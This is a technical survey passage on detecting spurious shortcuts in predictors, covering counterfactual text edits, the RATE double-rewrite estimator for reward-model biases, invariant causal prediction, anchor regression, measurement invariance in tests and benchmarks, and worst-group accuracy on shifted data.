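Comparing BERT with RoBERTa also helps account for faulty edits. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted edits and judged that, on a strict count, five had changed the correct label, for instance by softening "never" to "rarely". If 10% of all edits did so, the average probability could fall by up to 10 points even if the model used no shortcut, which is more than the drop for negation words. But such edits should have affected RoBERTa as well. RoBERTa responded only slightly to the edits for those three rules, which suggests that BERT's larger drops come from a shortcut.

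However, part of the gap may reflect the number of pairs. Every rule with at least 93 pairs passed for both classifiers, and the four that failed for RoBERTa had between 27 and 78. The rule with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, failed for both. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a classifier doesn't necessarily rely on a strong correlation in the data. That is true in general, but this rule had only 27 pairs, and its average drop for BERT was nearly as large as the drop for negation words. They calculate that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the result is better described as inconclusive.

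For sentiment, the method confirmed none of the patterns it tested. It found ten strongly associated patterns, such as the presence of "stupid" or "terrible", in each of two collections of film reviews. Thirteen of the twenty had enough examples to test, and removing them lowered BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. The researchers expected this, because sentiment words express what the task measures. The design also makes the result likely, because an edit that removes "terrible" from a negative review must keep the review negative by leaving or adding other evidence of a bad opinion. The test shows that BERT doesn't depend on those particular words, but it may well depend on sentiment words as a whole.

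In a further task, detecting toxic comments, all ten rules passed for both classifiers. But when several patterns occurred in one comment, GPT-4o removed them together, so each rule's measured effect included the others' effects. When it removed one pattern at a time, the rule for interjections no longer passed for BERT. The paired test also compares each change in probability with zero, but a harmless rewording might also have changed the probabilities.

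### Rewriting twice

One way to correct for an edit's side effects is to subtract the effect of a null edit. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) does this for systems that answer questions from a supplied text. It replaces the correct answer in the text with a placeholder and, as a control, replaces other words with the same placeholder. Both edits insert the placeholder, so subtracting the performance drop in the control from the drop when the answer is replaced cancels the placeholder's own effect.

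Reber and colleagues cancel the side effects of rewriting by doing it twice. They study reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Let *R*(*y*) be the score of a response *y*, let *w* be 1 if the response has the attribute of interest and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite that gives the response the value *w*. The single-rewrite estimator compares the original with a rewrite:

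$$
\hat\tau_{\text{single}} = \text{average of }
\begin{cases}
R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1,\\
R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if } w=0.
\end{cases}
$$

The RATE estimator replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, which has the original value of the attribute again:

$$
\hat\tau_{\text{RATE}} = \text{average of }
\begin{cases}
R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } w=1,\\
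R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if } w=0.
\end{cases}
$$

To test this, the researchers needed an attribute that should have no effect, and chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. In this example, 30% of the words have typos:

| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe of…" | Yes | −7.6 |
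| Rewrite | "Great to see some of…" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some of…" | Yes | −5.6 |

GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked, so the single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that initial vowels lower the reward. RATE compares two rewritten versions, both with correct spelling, so its estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Over the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

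RATE's guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that the accidental changes have the same distribution whichever way the rewriter changes the attribute. The second is that the score is a sum, *g*(*w*) + *h*(*u*), where *g* depends on the attribute and on everything that rewriting leaves alone, and *h* on the features *u* that rewriting may change by accident. If *u*₀, *u*₁ and *u*₂ are these features in the original, the rewrite and the rewrite of the rewrite, then for a response with *w* = 1

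$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{single} &= g(1)-g(0) + h(u_0)-h(u_1),\\
\text{RATE} &= g(1)-g(0) + h(u_2)-h(u_1).
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the first assumption, *h*(*u*₂) and *h*(*u*₁) have the same average, so RATE recovers the effect of the attribute. The rewriter can make different mistakes each time, as long as these averages match. The single-rewrite estimate compares a rewrite with the original text, so it also includes the difference between *h*(*u*₁) and *h*(*u*₀).

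### When the errors don't cancel

The first assumption fails if rewriting in the two directions causes different unintended changes. Suppose length has no effect on a reward model's score, but a bulleted list adds 0.5 points. If the rewriter adds a list whenever it lengthens a response and removes it whenever it shortens one, RATE will report a length effect of 0.5. Unintended changes can also accumulate. If each rewrite makes the text slightly more formal, the second version will be more formal than the first, and that difference will remain in the estimate.

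The second assumption fails if the attribute interacts with the accidental changes. For example, length might raise a reward model's score for tidy responses but not for untidy ones. Since both of RATE's versions are tidy, the estimate would apply only to tidy responses.

Some attributes can't be changed without changing something else. In one example, making a response more negative turned a list of what a criminal justice degree prepares people to do into a list of what it doesn't. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Under RATE, this would count as a large effect of sentiment, but the negative version was probably also false. In another case, the original response asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". GPT-4o was asked to make it more positive but explained the service instead, and the second rewrite kept the explanation. Neutral text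 can also be hard to rewrite, as when the rewrite of a question about folding clothes included the words "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues therefore read samples of the rewrites and avoid datasets where the attribute is poorly defined.

They also ran a numerical check, measuring the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should be close to zero. They changed the mix of reviews step by step until all the positive ones were long and all the negative ones short. RATE's estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. An estimate that changes with the mix still includes the effect of something else, but a stable estimate is evidence only about the correlations that the tester varied, so this check would not reveal the bulleted lists.

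### Biases of reward models

Many researchers have reported that reward models favour long answers. Reber and colleagues tested several leading reward models and found much larger length effects when they compared the average scores of long and short responses than when they used RATE. They conclude that the reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of comparing averages. One of the models had been trained to reduce several biases of another, including length bias. It had improved less by RATE's measure than by the simple comparison, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

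The individual scores show how this can happen. In eight randomly chosen answers printed in the paper, all from a collection of plain-language explanations, the longer version scores 0.019 higher on average with a single rewrite, but only 0.002 higher with two. Lengthening one loosely punctuated answer about video games raised its score from 0.117 to 0.155. Shortening it again lowered the score only to 0.147, so most of the gain probably came from tidying the text.

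But the second rewrite can't restore content that the first one removed. When GPT-4o shortened a long answer about leaving the website Digg and then lengthened it again, it added filler about what "a journey" the move had been. For answers that start out long, RATE therefore mostly measures the effect of padding. A reward model that favours long answers because they contain more information would show little effect of length.

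Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found significant length effects in all five reward models they tested, but in different directions. They used school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. An older reward model did no better than chance at choosing the concise correct answer over the incorrect one, but it usually preferred the padded correct answer to the incorrect one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, rejected the padded answer more often than the concise correct one. Only the padded answers had been rewritten, so tidier writing might explain part of the older model's preference for them, but not the newer models' penalty.

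The same reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. A small preference for a direct correct answer may be reasonable, but all five models also scored a confident wrong answer higher than a hesitant one.

Human judgements help show which of these preferences are faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of responses in which one was longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. They gave the pairs to four reward models and three language models acting as judges, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with it more than half the time. The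 reward models and people both strongly preferred lists, and disagreed in only about 15% of cases. The language-model judges chose the flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

If people also prefer lists, "formatting should not affect the score" may be the wrong invariance for a model meant to predict human preferences, though it may still be right for one meant to judge accuracy. *BiasReducer* (2026) allows for such exceptions by defining length or confidence as a bias only when the user's request or the evidence doesn't justify it.

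Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the training data of their four reward models. When only one of two responses was structured, such as a list, annotators had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time. *UNMASK* found similar patterns in RewardBench2, a set of responses for testing reward models. In its mathematics section, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" had an odds ratio of 22.7 for being in the preferred response. *UNMASK* did not test whether any reward model uses the phrase to score responses.

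Features such as length and flattery also tend to occur together in ordinary responses. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Bias Substitution* that suppressing one such feature can shift a model's training towards another. When they penalised length while training a small language model, its answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions.

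## Comparing sites, sources and groups without editing inputs

A tester may be unable to edit the suspected feature cleanly, as with the photoacoustic images whose device could still be identified after correction. If the data come from several hospitals, years or other environments, the tester can compare real cases across them instead.

Suppose 40% of the patients at hospital A have a disease, but only 10% at hospital B. A sound predictor gives diseased patients an average score of 0.80 and healthy patients 0.20, whichever hospital they attend. Its overall average is still higher at A:

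$$0.4\times 0.80+0.6\times 0.20=0.44 \;\text{ at A}, \qquad 0.1\times 0.80+0.9\times 0.20=0.26 \;\text{ at B}.$$

This gap reflects the difference in prevalence, and a predictor would have to be faulty to close it. If scores for diseased patients stayed the same, the predictor could match A's average of 0.44 at B only by giving healthy patients there a score of 0.40, twice their score at A.

Now suppose that diseased patients' scores average 0.80 at A and 0.62 at B. Prevalence can't explain this difference, because everyone in the comparison has the disease. The overall average at B falls only from 0.26 to 0.24, so a tester comparing overall averages would probably miss it. Comparing patients with the same label reveals the difference but leaves fewer cases. With 100 patients from each hospital, the comparison uses 40 diseased patients from A and 10 from B. If their scores have a standard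 deviation of 0.25, the difference of 0.18 is only about two standard errors.

The label may also be too coarse. Suppose a sound predictor gives mild cases 0.60 and severe cases 0.90 at both hospitals. If two-thirds of the diseased patients at A are severe cases, but only one in 15 at B, the average is 0.80 at A and 0.62 at B. Before attributing the gap to the scanner, the tester should compare patients whose disease is equally severe.

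Comparing patients with the same label is right when the label causes the input, but it can create false differences when the input causes the label, as it did for the helpful reviews. If a predictor forecasts heart attacks from age and blood pressure, the tester should instead check whether patients of the same age and blood pressure have the same risk at both hospitals.

### Features whose relation to the label is stable

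Invariant causal prediction, a method from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, asks this question about every possible set of features. In its linear form, a set *S* is invariant if one equation describes the label in every environment *e*:

$$Y^e=\mu+\gamma^\top X_S^e+\varepsilon^e,$$

where the constant *μ*, the coefficients *γ* and the distribution of the error *ε* are the same everywhere, and the error is independent of the features in *S*. The direct causes of the label form such a set, provided that the environments don't alter the label other than through those causes.

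The method tests each set of features, including the empty one, and discards those whose coefficients or error variance differ between environments. It then reports only the features that all the remaining sets share. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the method keeps the true set with at least 95% probability. Whenever it does, every reported feature belongs to the true set, so the guarantee holds without a correction for the number of sets tested.

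Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. One gene's activity varied more when experimenters knocked out other genes than when they didn't, so the empty set failed. Peters and colleagues found no significant difference after accounting for a second gene's activity, so the set containing that gene passed.

A feature the method doesn't report isn't necessarily spurious. Suppose the sets {smoking, blood pressure} and {smoking, age} both survive. The method reports only smoking, although blood pressure or age may also be a cause. A feature that appears in no surviving set is more suspicious, since the true set survives at least 95% of the time. If a predictor relies on such a feature, that feature is a good candidate for a shortcut.

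The method is unsuitable for the two hospitals with different prevalence, 40% at A and 10% at B. Suppose that at both hospitals a shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. A patient with the shadow has the disease with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, at A but only 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), or 50%, at B. Because these probabilities differ, the test would reject the shadow even though it is legitimate evidence of disease.

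Images and texts also lack a ready-made list of features. Invariant risk minimization, which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead learns features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. A network Φ turns the input into features, and a classifier *w* turns the features into an answer. With *R*ᵉ for the average loss in environment *e*, training solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e.$$

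Because the constraint is hard to enforce, developers usually replace it with a penalty on how much a small change in *w* would reduce the loss in each environment. This allows some instability in exchange for accuracy. Differences in prevalence are a problem here too, because the best classifier based on the shadow differs between A and B.

### Choosing how large a shift to guard against

Exact invariance can discard useful information. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling cows from camels. If 95% of the animals appear on their usual background (grass for cows, sand for camels) in one environment and 70% do in another, an invariant predictor ignores the background. Ignoring it is best if the pattern may reverse, but the background would still help in any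 environment where more than half of the animals appear on their usual one.

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed, lets the user choose how large a change to guard against. An anchor *A* is a variable that shifts the data without being affected by them, such as the hospital. For a linear predictor with coefficients *b*, let *r* = *Y* − *X*ᵀ*b* be its error and *P*ₐ*r* the average error at the patient's hospital. The method chooses

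$$b^{\gamma}=\arg\min_b\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r-P_A r)^2\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r)^2\big].$$

The first term is the variation of errors within hospitals, and the second is the variation between hospitals. Setting *γ* to 1 gives ordinary least squares. A higher *γ* puts more weight on making the average error equal across hospitals. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the objective equals the largest mean squared error under shifts that act in the same directions as the anchor's shifts in the training data and are at most √*γ* times as large.

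In their example, *A* is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and *H* is a hidden variable. The equations are

$$X=A+H+\varepsilon_X,\qquad Y=X+2H+\varepsilon_Y,$$

where *H* and both errors have variance 1. The true effect of *X* on *Y* is 1, but *H* raises both, so ordinary regression overestimates it. Solving for the anchor coefficient gives *b* = (4 + *γ*)/(2 + *γ*). The table shows the mean squared error when a new hospital shifts *X* by a fixed amount.

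| *γ* | Coefficient | Error, no shift | Error, shift of 1.8 | Error, shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 28.0 |
| 1 (ordinary regression) | 1.67 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 14.3 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With *γ* = 5, the predictor minimizes the worst-case error over shifts of up to √5, or about 2.2. Using the true effect of 1 gives the same error at every shift, but it is the best choice in the table only for shifts above about 3.5.

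The theorem holds for any coefficients, so a tester can also apply it to a linear predictor that someone else has trained. For the ordinary regression in the example, shifts of up to 2.2 could raise the error to 5.4. A tester who had set a limit of 5 in advance would reject that regression. Refitting with a larger *γ* can also reveal dependence on a hidden variable. In the example, it moves the coefficient from 1.67 towards 1.

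This protection depends on how the training hospitals differ. If they differ only in the calibration of a blood test, no value of *γ* protects against a new staining method. Knowing the causes does not always help either. In another example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, the shift acts on the hidden variable, and the true causal coefficient predicts worse than ordinary regression at every size of shift.

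### Test questions that favour one group

Psychologists face a similar problem when a test question doesn't mean quite the same to every group. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. A difference in average scores isn't enough to establish this, since the groups may differ in ability.

For questionnaires and tests in general, the corresponding requirement is measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving language models tests designed for people, uses a definition that Meredith published in 1993. If *ξ* is the ability or trait, *g* the group and *F* the distribution of the score *X*, then

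$$F(X\mid \xi,g)=F(X\mid \xi).$$

This is like comparing patients with the same label, except that *ξ* is unobserved, so the tester has to estimate it from the same answers whose fairness is in doubt.

A common model treats each answer as a straight-line function of the trait *η*. For question *p* and a person in group *g*,

$$y_{pg}=\nu_{pg}+\lambda_{pg}\,\eta+\varepsilon_{pg}.$$

Metric invariance requires equal slopes *λ* in all groups, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts *ν* as well. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that under metric invariance, a one-unit increase in the trait has the same meaning in every group. Comparing group averages by traditional methods requires scalar invariance. For example, a predictor might score several findings on each image, with *η* as the severity of the disease. If *ν* for one finding differs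 between two hospitals, patients at one hospital get higher scores for that finding than equally sick patients at the other.

*Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (Van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) compared the willingness of 570 psychologists and 504 psychiatrists in the Netherlands to implement a new payment policy. Psychiatrists scored lower on all four statements, by 0.19, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.32 points, and a model with equal slopes and intercepts fitted significantly worse than one with equal slopes alone. If the statements reflect willingness equally strongly, a uniform gap would look like lower willingness, so only the differences between the gaps suggest that a statement works differently for the two groups.

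Partial invariance lets the most deviant intercepts differ and keeps the others equal, which works when a few questions are at fault. When many questions differ slightly, van de Schoot and colleagues recommend approximate invariance, which treats every difference between intercepts as probably close to zero. For example, a normal prior with variance 0.01 assumes that 95% of the differences lie within about 0.2 of zero. If the data alone put a difference at 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, this prior halves the estimate to 0.15. With a standard error of 0.03, the estimate stays at about 0.28. The prior variance sets how much difference is tolerated, but a large difference still shows up if there is enough data.

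With many groups, deciding by hand which parameters may differ becomes impractical. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014), in *IRT studies of many groups*, describe the alignment method, which fits each group separately and then chooses the groups' average traits and variances to minimise

$$F=\sum_p\sum_{g_1<g_2}w_{g_1g_2}\big[f(\lambda_{pg_1}-\lambda_{pg_2})+f(\nu_{pg_1}-\nu_{pg_2})\big],$$

where the weights *w* depend on the pair of groups and *f*(*x*) is roughly √|*x*|. Because of the square root, one large difference costs less than several medium ones with the same total.

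Suppose a predictor scores five findings, each equally sensitive to severity. Patients at site B score 0.3 lower than patients at site A on four findings and 0.9 lower on the fifth. Alignment looks for the difference in severity that gives the smallest penalty, which is the sum of the square roots of the score differences left unexplained. If patients at both sites are equally sick, the penalty is 4√0.3 + √0.9, or about 3.1. If patients at B are less sick by 0.3, only a difference of 0.6 on the fifth finding remains, and the penalty is √0.6, or about 0.8. The second explanation has the smaller penalty, so alignment adopts it and flags the fifth finding.

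But the data are equally consistent with patients at B being less sick by 0.9 and the scanner there raising the other four scores by 0.6. Muthén and Asparouhov acknowledge that when most questions shift by the same amount, alignment treats the shifted ones as sound and flags the rest. This is a serious risk with scanners, because a scanner affects the whole image and can shift most findings together. Outside evidence, such as slides scanned at both hospitals, would distinguish the two explanations.

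One rough rule is to trust alignment when at most 25% of the parameters differ between groups. In a test of civic knowledge that 14 countries gave in 1999 and 2009, 33% of the thresholds (which act as intercepts) and 11% of the slopes differed, or 22% on average. Simulations based on these estimates recovered the group averages well. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025) objects that alignment doesn't directly estimate how much each question favours a group, which makes it better suited to comparing group averages than to finding faulty questions. A tester looking for spurious dependence usually needs to find the faulty questions.

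### Language models as test takers

Researchers have recently applied these methods to benchmarks, with language models in place of students. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined 81 models' responses to 398 items from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. Models that are closed or available only through an interface passed 77.6% of the items on average, compared with 50.7% for models with downloadable weights, but no item showed differential functioning between these groups. As with the two hospitals, averages can differ widely even when comparable cases are treated equally.

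For each item, they divided the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse and compared groups within each band. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of responses with no group differences. A comparison of 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models flagged 13 items. When they estimated the tendency separately for direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text, only one item was still flagged. The original matching may have been too coarse, like a disease label that ignores severity. But the finer estimates come from the same items and could hide real differences between developers.

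Translation provides a test of whether an apparently harmless change leaves a question equally difficult. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated versions of MGSM, a set of mathematics problems, and Global MMLU, a broader knowledge test. They modelled the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-b_j)}},$$

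where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* the question's difficulty. They used the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages to put each language on the same scale as English.

On average, 48.3% of the remaining MGSM questions and 31.8% of those in Global MMLU were significantly easier or harder than in English, after accounting for overall performance in each language. In Swahili, the shares were 63% and 69%. A model that reasons equally well in two languages can therefore differ in accuracy between them because translation changed particular questions. This test would not detect a change that made every question harder by the same amount, because it would look like lower ability in that language.

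Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for questions that favour particular model families, such as Llama or Qwen, after adjusting for several dimensions of ability. They kept the half of each benchmark with the smallest family differences and ranked the models again. In four of five benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11–25% for random halves of the same composition. In the fifth, WinoGrande, the selected questions had no more effect than random ones. In the other four, pairs from the same family also swapped more often than expected, so family differences explain only part of the result. No family had a consistent advantage.

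Differences between groups of questions can also expose a shortcut. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) analyses 1,348 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It estimates how much better or worse each model does depending on which answer is correct, after accounting for the model's overall performance and each question's difficulty. A model that does well mainly when "yes" is correct may simply favour "yes". But questions with different correct answers may also require different skills, so this pattern justifies further testing but does not prove that the model uses a shortcut.

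### Environments that differ too little

Comparing environments reveals an unstable relation only if the relation changes between them. Suppose both hospitals send sicker patients to their newer scanner in the same proportion. The link between scanner and disease is then equally strong at A and B, and more patients won't reveal that it is a shortcut. If the environments are identical, the empty set passes the test of Peters and colleagues, so their method reports no features.

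Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this diversity with a parameter *γ*, unrelated to the penalty in anchor regression. The parameter measures how much the average spurious features differ between environments for cases with the same core features. In their model, the spurious features depend on the label with a strength that can vary by environment. If that strength is the same everywhere, no amount of data is enough to identify the core features.

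If the environments do differ, the data needed depend on how much. Let there be *d* features, a core part with *k* dimensions, and *n* cases from each of *m* environments. For linear relations and normally distributed data, the critical number of cases per environment is proportional to

$$n^*\propto\frac{k(d-k)}{m\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than half this number, every method's worst-case error in locating the core part stays above a fixed level. Some method achieves an expected squared error of at most a constant times *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*nm γ*²) with more than twice this number. Halving the diversity *γ* therefore quadruples the data needed. When diversity is fixed and sufficient, the best achievable squared error is proportional to *k*(*d* − *k*)/(*nm*). These rates assume unlimited computing time.

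The formula for *n*\* also assumes that the environments vary the spurious features in every direction. In general, that takes at least *d* − *k* + 1 environments, or 17 for 20 features with a four-dimensional core, though simpler structures can need fewer. One set of simulations used four environments and 20 features by default, with four of the features core. The share of selected features that were core rose from 20% at *γ* = 0.1 to 100% at *γ* = 0.6. Choosing four features at random would also give 20%.

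Results on images are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues compared ordinary training with invariant risk minimization on coloured digits, celebrity photographs and waterbirds.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, low diversity | Ordinary training, high diversity | Invariant risk minimization, low diversity | Invariant risk minimization, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 54% | 76% | 61% | 84% |
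| Celebrities | 76% | 89% | 82% | 90% |
| Waterbirds | 68% | 84% | 74% | 86% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. Both methods improved with diversity, but for the photographs "high diversity" meant removing a bias shared by the environments, which also weakened the shortcut. This probably explains why ordinary training, which doesn't compare environments, improved even more on these two datasets than invariant risk minimization did. With the coloured digits, the low-diversity environments shared the same link between colour and label, so the seven-point advantage of invariant risk minimization there must have another cause, such as a general effect of the penalty on training.

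Before collecting more data, researchers can quickly calculate each feature's correlation with the label in every environment. If the correlations hardly vary, Zhou and colleagues recommend finding more diverse environments rather than more cases from similar ones.

### When the search takes too long

Finding the invariant features may be impractical even with sufficiently diverse data. With 30 features, invariant causal prediction has to test 2³⁰, or about a billion, sets. Gu and colleagues prove that deciding whether any non-empty set of features has the same non-zero linear relation to the label in two environments is NP-hard, even with exact knowledge of all the correlations. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

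Zhou and colleagues prove a related result about learning from samples. They describe data from as few as two environments in which a single direction (a weighted combination of features) is both predictive and invariant. An exhaustive search can find this direction from polynomially many samples, but any polynomial-time algorithm that came within a fixed distance of it would also solve a search problem they assume is hard.

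The result depends on an assumption about a search problem. The task is to find a hidden combination of a few features that predicts the label, given samples that a computer can generate quickly without knowing the combination. The researchers assume that there is a problem of this kind that exhaustive search can solve from a moderate number of samples but no fast algorithm can. The planted clique problem, which is to find a fully connected group of points hidden in a random network, motivates this assumption, but they don't derive the assumption from that problem's presumed difficulty.

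To build their example, they take samples from the hard problem and add one spurious feature,

$$W^e=\mu^e Y+\text{noise},$$

with a different *μ* in each environment. Comparing the covariance of *W* and *Y* across environments quickly reveals that *W* is unstable. The difficulty lies in finding the core direction among the other features. Someone who wants to train an invariant predictor has to solve that problem, but a tester who only wants to know whether an existing predictor uses *W* doesn't.

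The theorem also concerns the worst case. Fast methods can succeed in easier cases, such as when the core and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, because the tester can then check features one at a time. Gu and colleagues offer a compromise that penalises each feature according to how much predictions vary between environments when a model includes it. Checking only small combinations of features keeps the computation manageable, and increasing the penalty moves the result from the most accurate pooled predictor towards the invariant one. However, a method limited to small combinations reaches the invariant predictor only if the relations among the features are simple enough, and the user may not know whether they are.

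## Testing on data where the shortcut no longer works

A shortcut helps a predictor only while it is correlated with the label. A predictor that relies on the shortcut should make more mistakes on data where that correlation is weaker or reversed. Out-of-distribution evaluation, which tests a predictor on data that differ systematically from its training data, can therefore reveal a spurious dependence, but only if the correlation is weaker or reversed in the new data.

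Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so the training images of collapsed lungs often showed one, and the model learned to use the tube as a cue. Such a model could miss a collapsed lung that nobody has treated yet.

Suppose a tester runs this model on X-rays from a second hospital and its accuracy falls from 92.5% to 75.5%. The second hospital's images may be harder to read, or its doctors may label borderline cases differently. Or the hospital may take more of its X-rays before treatment, so that the tube is no longer correlated with the disease. Only this last explanation involves the shortcut.

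Accuracy can also drop because the new data contains harder cases. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) scored images by how much they confuse trained networks. New test sets contained a greater number of confusing images than the original ones, and this was a major source of the drop in accuracy. But an image can be confusing because its background suggests another class, as the sea suggests a ship, so the score doesn't fully separate difficulty from shortcuts.

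Accuracy well below chance is easier to interpret, because harder images can reduce a predictor to guessing but don't normally make it consistently wrong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added an artificial cue to clinical data and reversed its link with the label in the test set. When the link in training was extremely strong, ordinarily trained models relied on the cue completely and did worse than chance. Real shortcuts are rarely that dominant, so the tester usually has to break the result down further.

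### Separating the site from the cue

The tester can sort each hospital's cases by whether the tube and the label agree. They agree when a collapsed lung has a tube or a normal lung has none. The accuracies in this table are invented.

| | Tube and label agree | Tube and label conflict | Cost of a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
| New hospital | 88% | 63% | 25 points |
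| Cost of the new hospital | 7 points | 7 points | |

Moving to the new hospital costs 7 points whether or not the tube is misleading, and a misleading tube costs 25 points at either hospital. If tube and label agree in 90% of cases at the old hospital and 50% at the new one, the overall accuracies are

$$0.9\times 95+0.1\times 70=92.5 \;\text{ (old)}, \qquad 0.5\times 88+0.5\times 63=75.5 \;\text{ (new)}.$$

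Of the 17-point fall, 7 points come from the change of hospital and 10 from the larger share of cases where tube and label conflict. If tube and label had agreed in 90% of cases at the new hospital too, overall accuracy would have fallen only to 85.5%. That fall would have come entirely from the change of hospital, so the overall figures would have provided no evidence about the tube.

The old hospital's row shows that accuracy is 25 points lower on conflicting cases, so a tester with enough of those cases from the old hospital doesn't need a second hospital to find the drop. The second hospital shows whether the drop is the same elsewhere. If it isn't, the site and the conflict interact. Suppose accuracy on conflicting cases at the new hospital were 48% instead of 63%. The drop there would be 40 points, perhaps because blurrier images of the lung make the predictor rely more on the tube.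 If accuracy were 80%, the drop would be only 8 points. The predictor might fail to detect the new hospital's type of tube, in which case the small drop wouldn't be evidence that it had stopped relying on tubes.

Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. A conflict raises the error rate by 25 percentage points at both hospitals, but it multiplies the rate by six at the old one (from 5% to 30%) and by about three at the new one (from 12% to 37%). Percentage points are the natural choice if every mistake does the same harm. Interactions are also hard to measure. With 200 cases in each of the four cells, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for the average effect of a conflict and about 11 for the interaction.

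Either harder images or different labelling could account for the 7 points, and the table doesn't show which. To find out, the tester can have the same doctors relabel a sample from both hospitals. Conflicting cases may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the tube. For example, patients without a tube may have smaller collapses, which are difficult for anyone to see. The tester should compare collapses of similar size, or check how much accuracy radiologists lose on the same cases. If they lose 10 points, the tube may explain only about 15 points of the predictor's 25-point loss, although the same images aren't always hard for both people and predictors.

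### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers often summarise such a table by its lowest entry, the worst-group accuracy. They usually form a group for each combination of cue and label, because a predictor may fail on untreated collapsed lungs but not on normal lungs with a tube.

The groups have to involve the suspected cue. Suppose half the patients at the old hospital have a collapsed lung, and the presence or absence of a tube matches the diagnosis in 90% of patients with the condition and 90% of those without it. Grouping by diagnosis alone or by tube alone gives 92.5% accuracy in every group, because each contains nine matching cases for every conflicting one. The same is true of grouping by sex if men and women have the same mix of cases. Only groups that combine tube and diagnosis reveal the 70% accuracy on conflicting cases. FMoW-WILDS, a benchmark of satellite images, scores classifiers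 by their accuracy in the worst-performing region of the world. That score can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails more often in some regions than in others.

The cases that conflict with the shortcut matter most, but they are often the smallest group. In a test set of 400 cases with 10% conflicts, accuracy on the conflicting cases is estimated from only 40. If the predictor gets 28 of them right, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 53% to 83%, and splitting the 40 by diagnosis gives even wider intervals.

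Reporting the lowest of several noisy accuracy figures also makes the predictor look worse than it is. If a predictor is 80% accurate in each of ten groups of 50 cases, the lowest observed accuracy averages about 71%. A tester can avoid this by naming the suspect group in advance, or by using half the data to find the worst group and the other half to measure accuracy on it.

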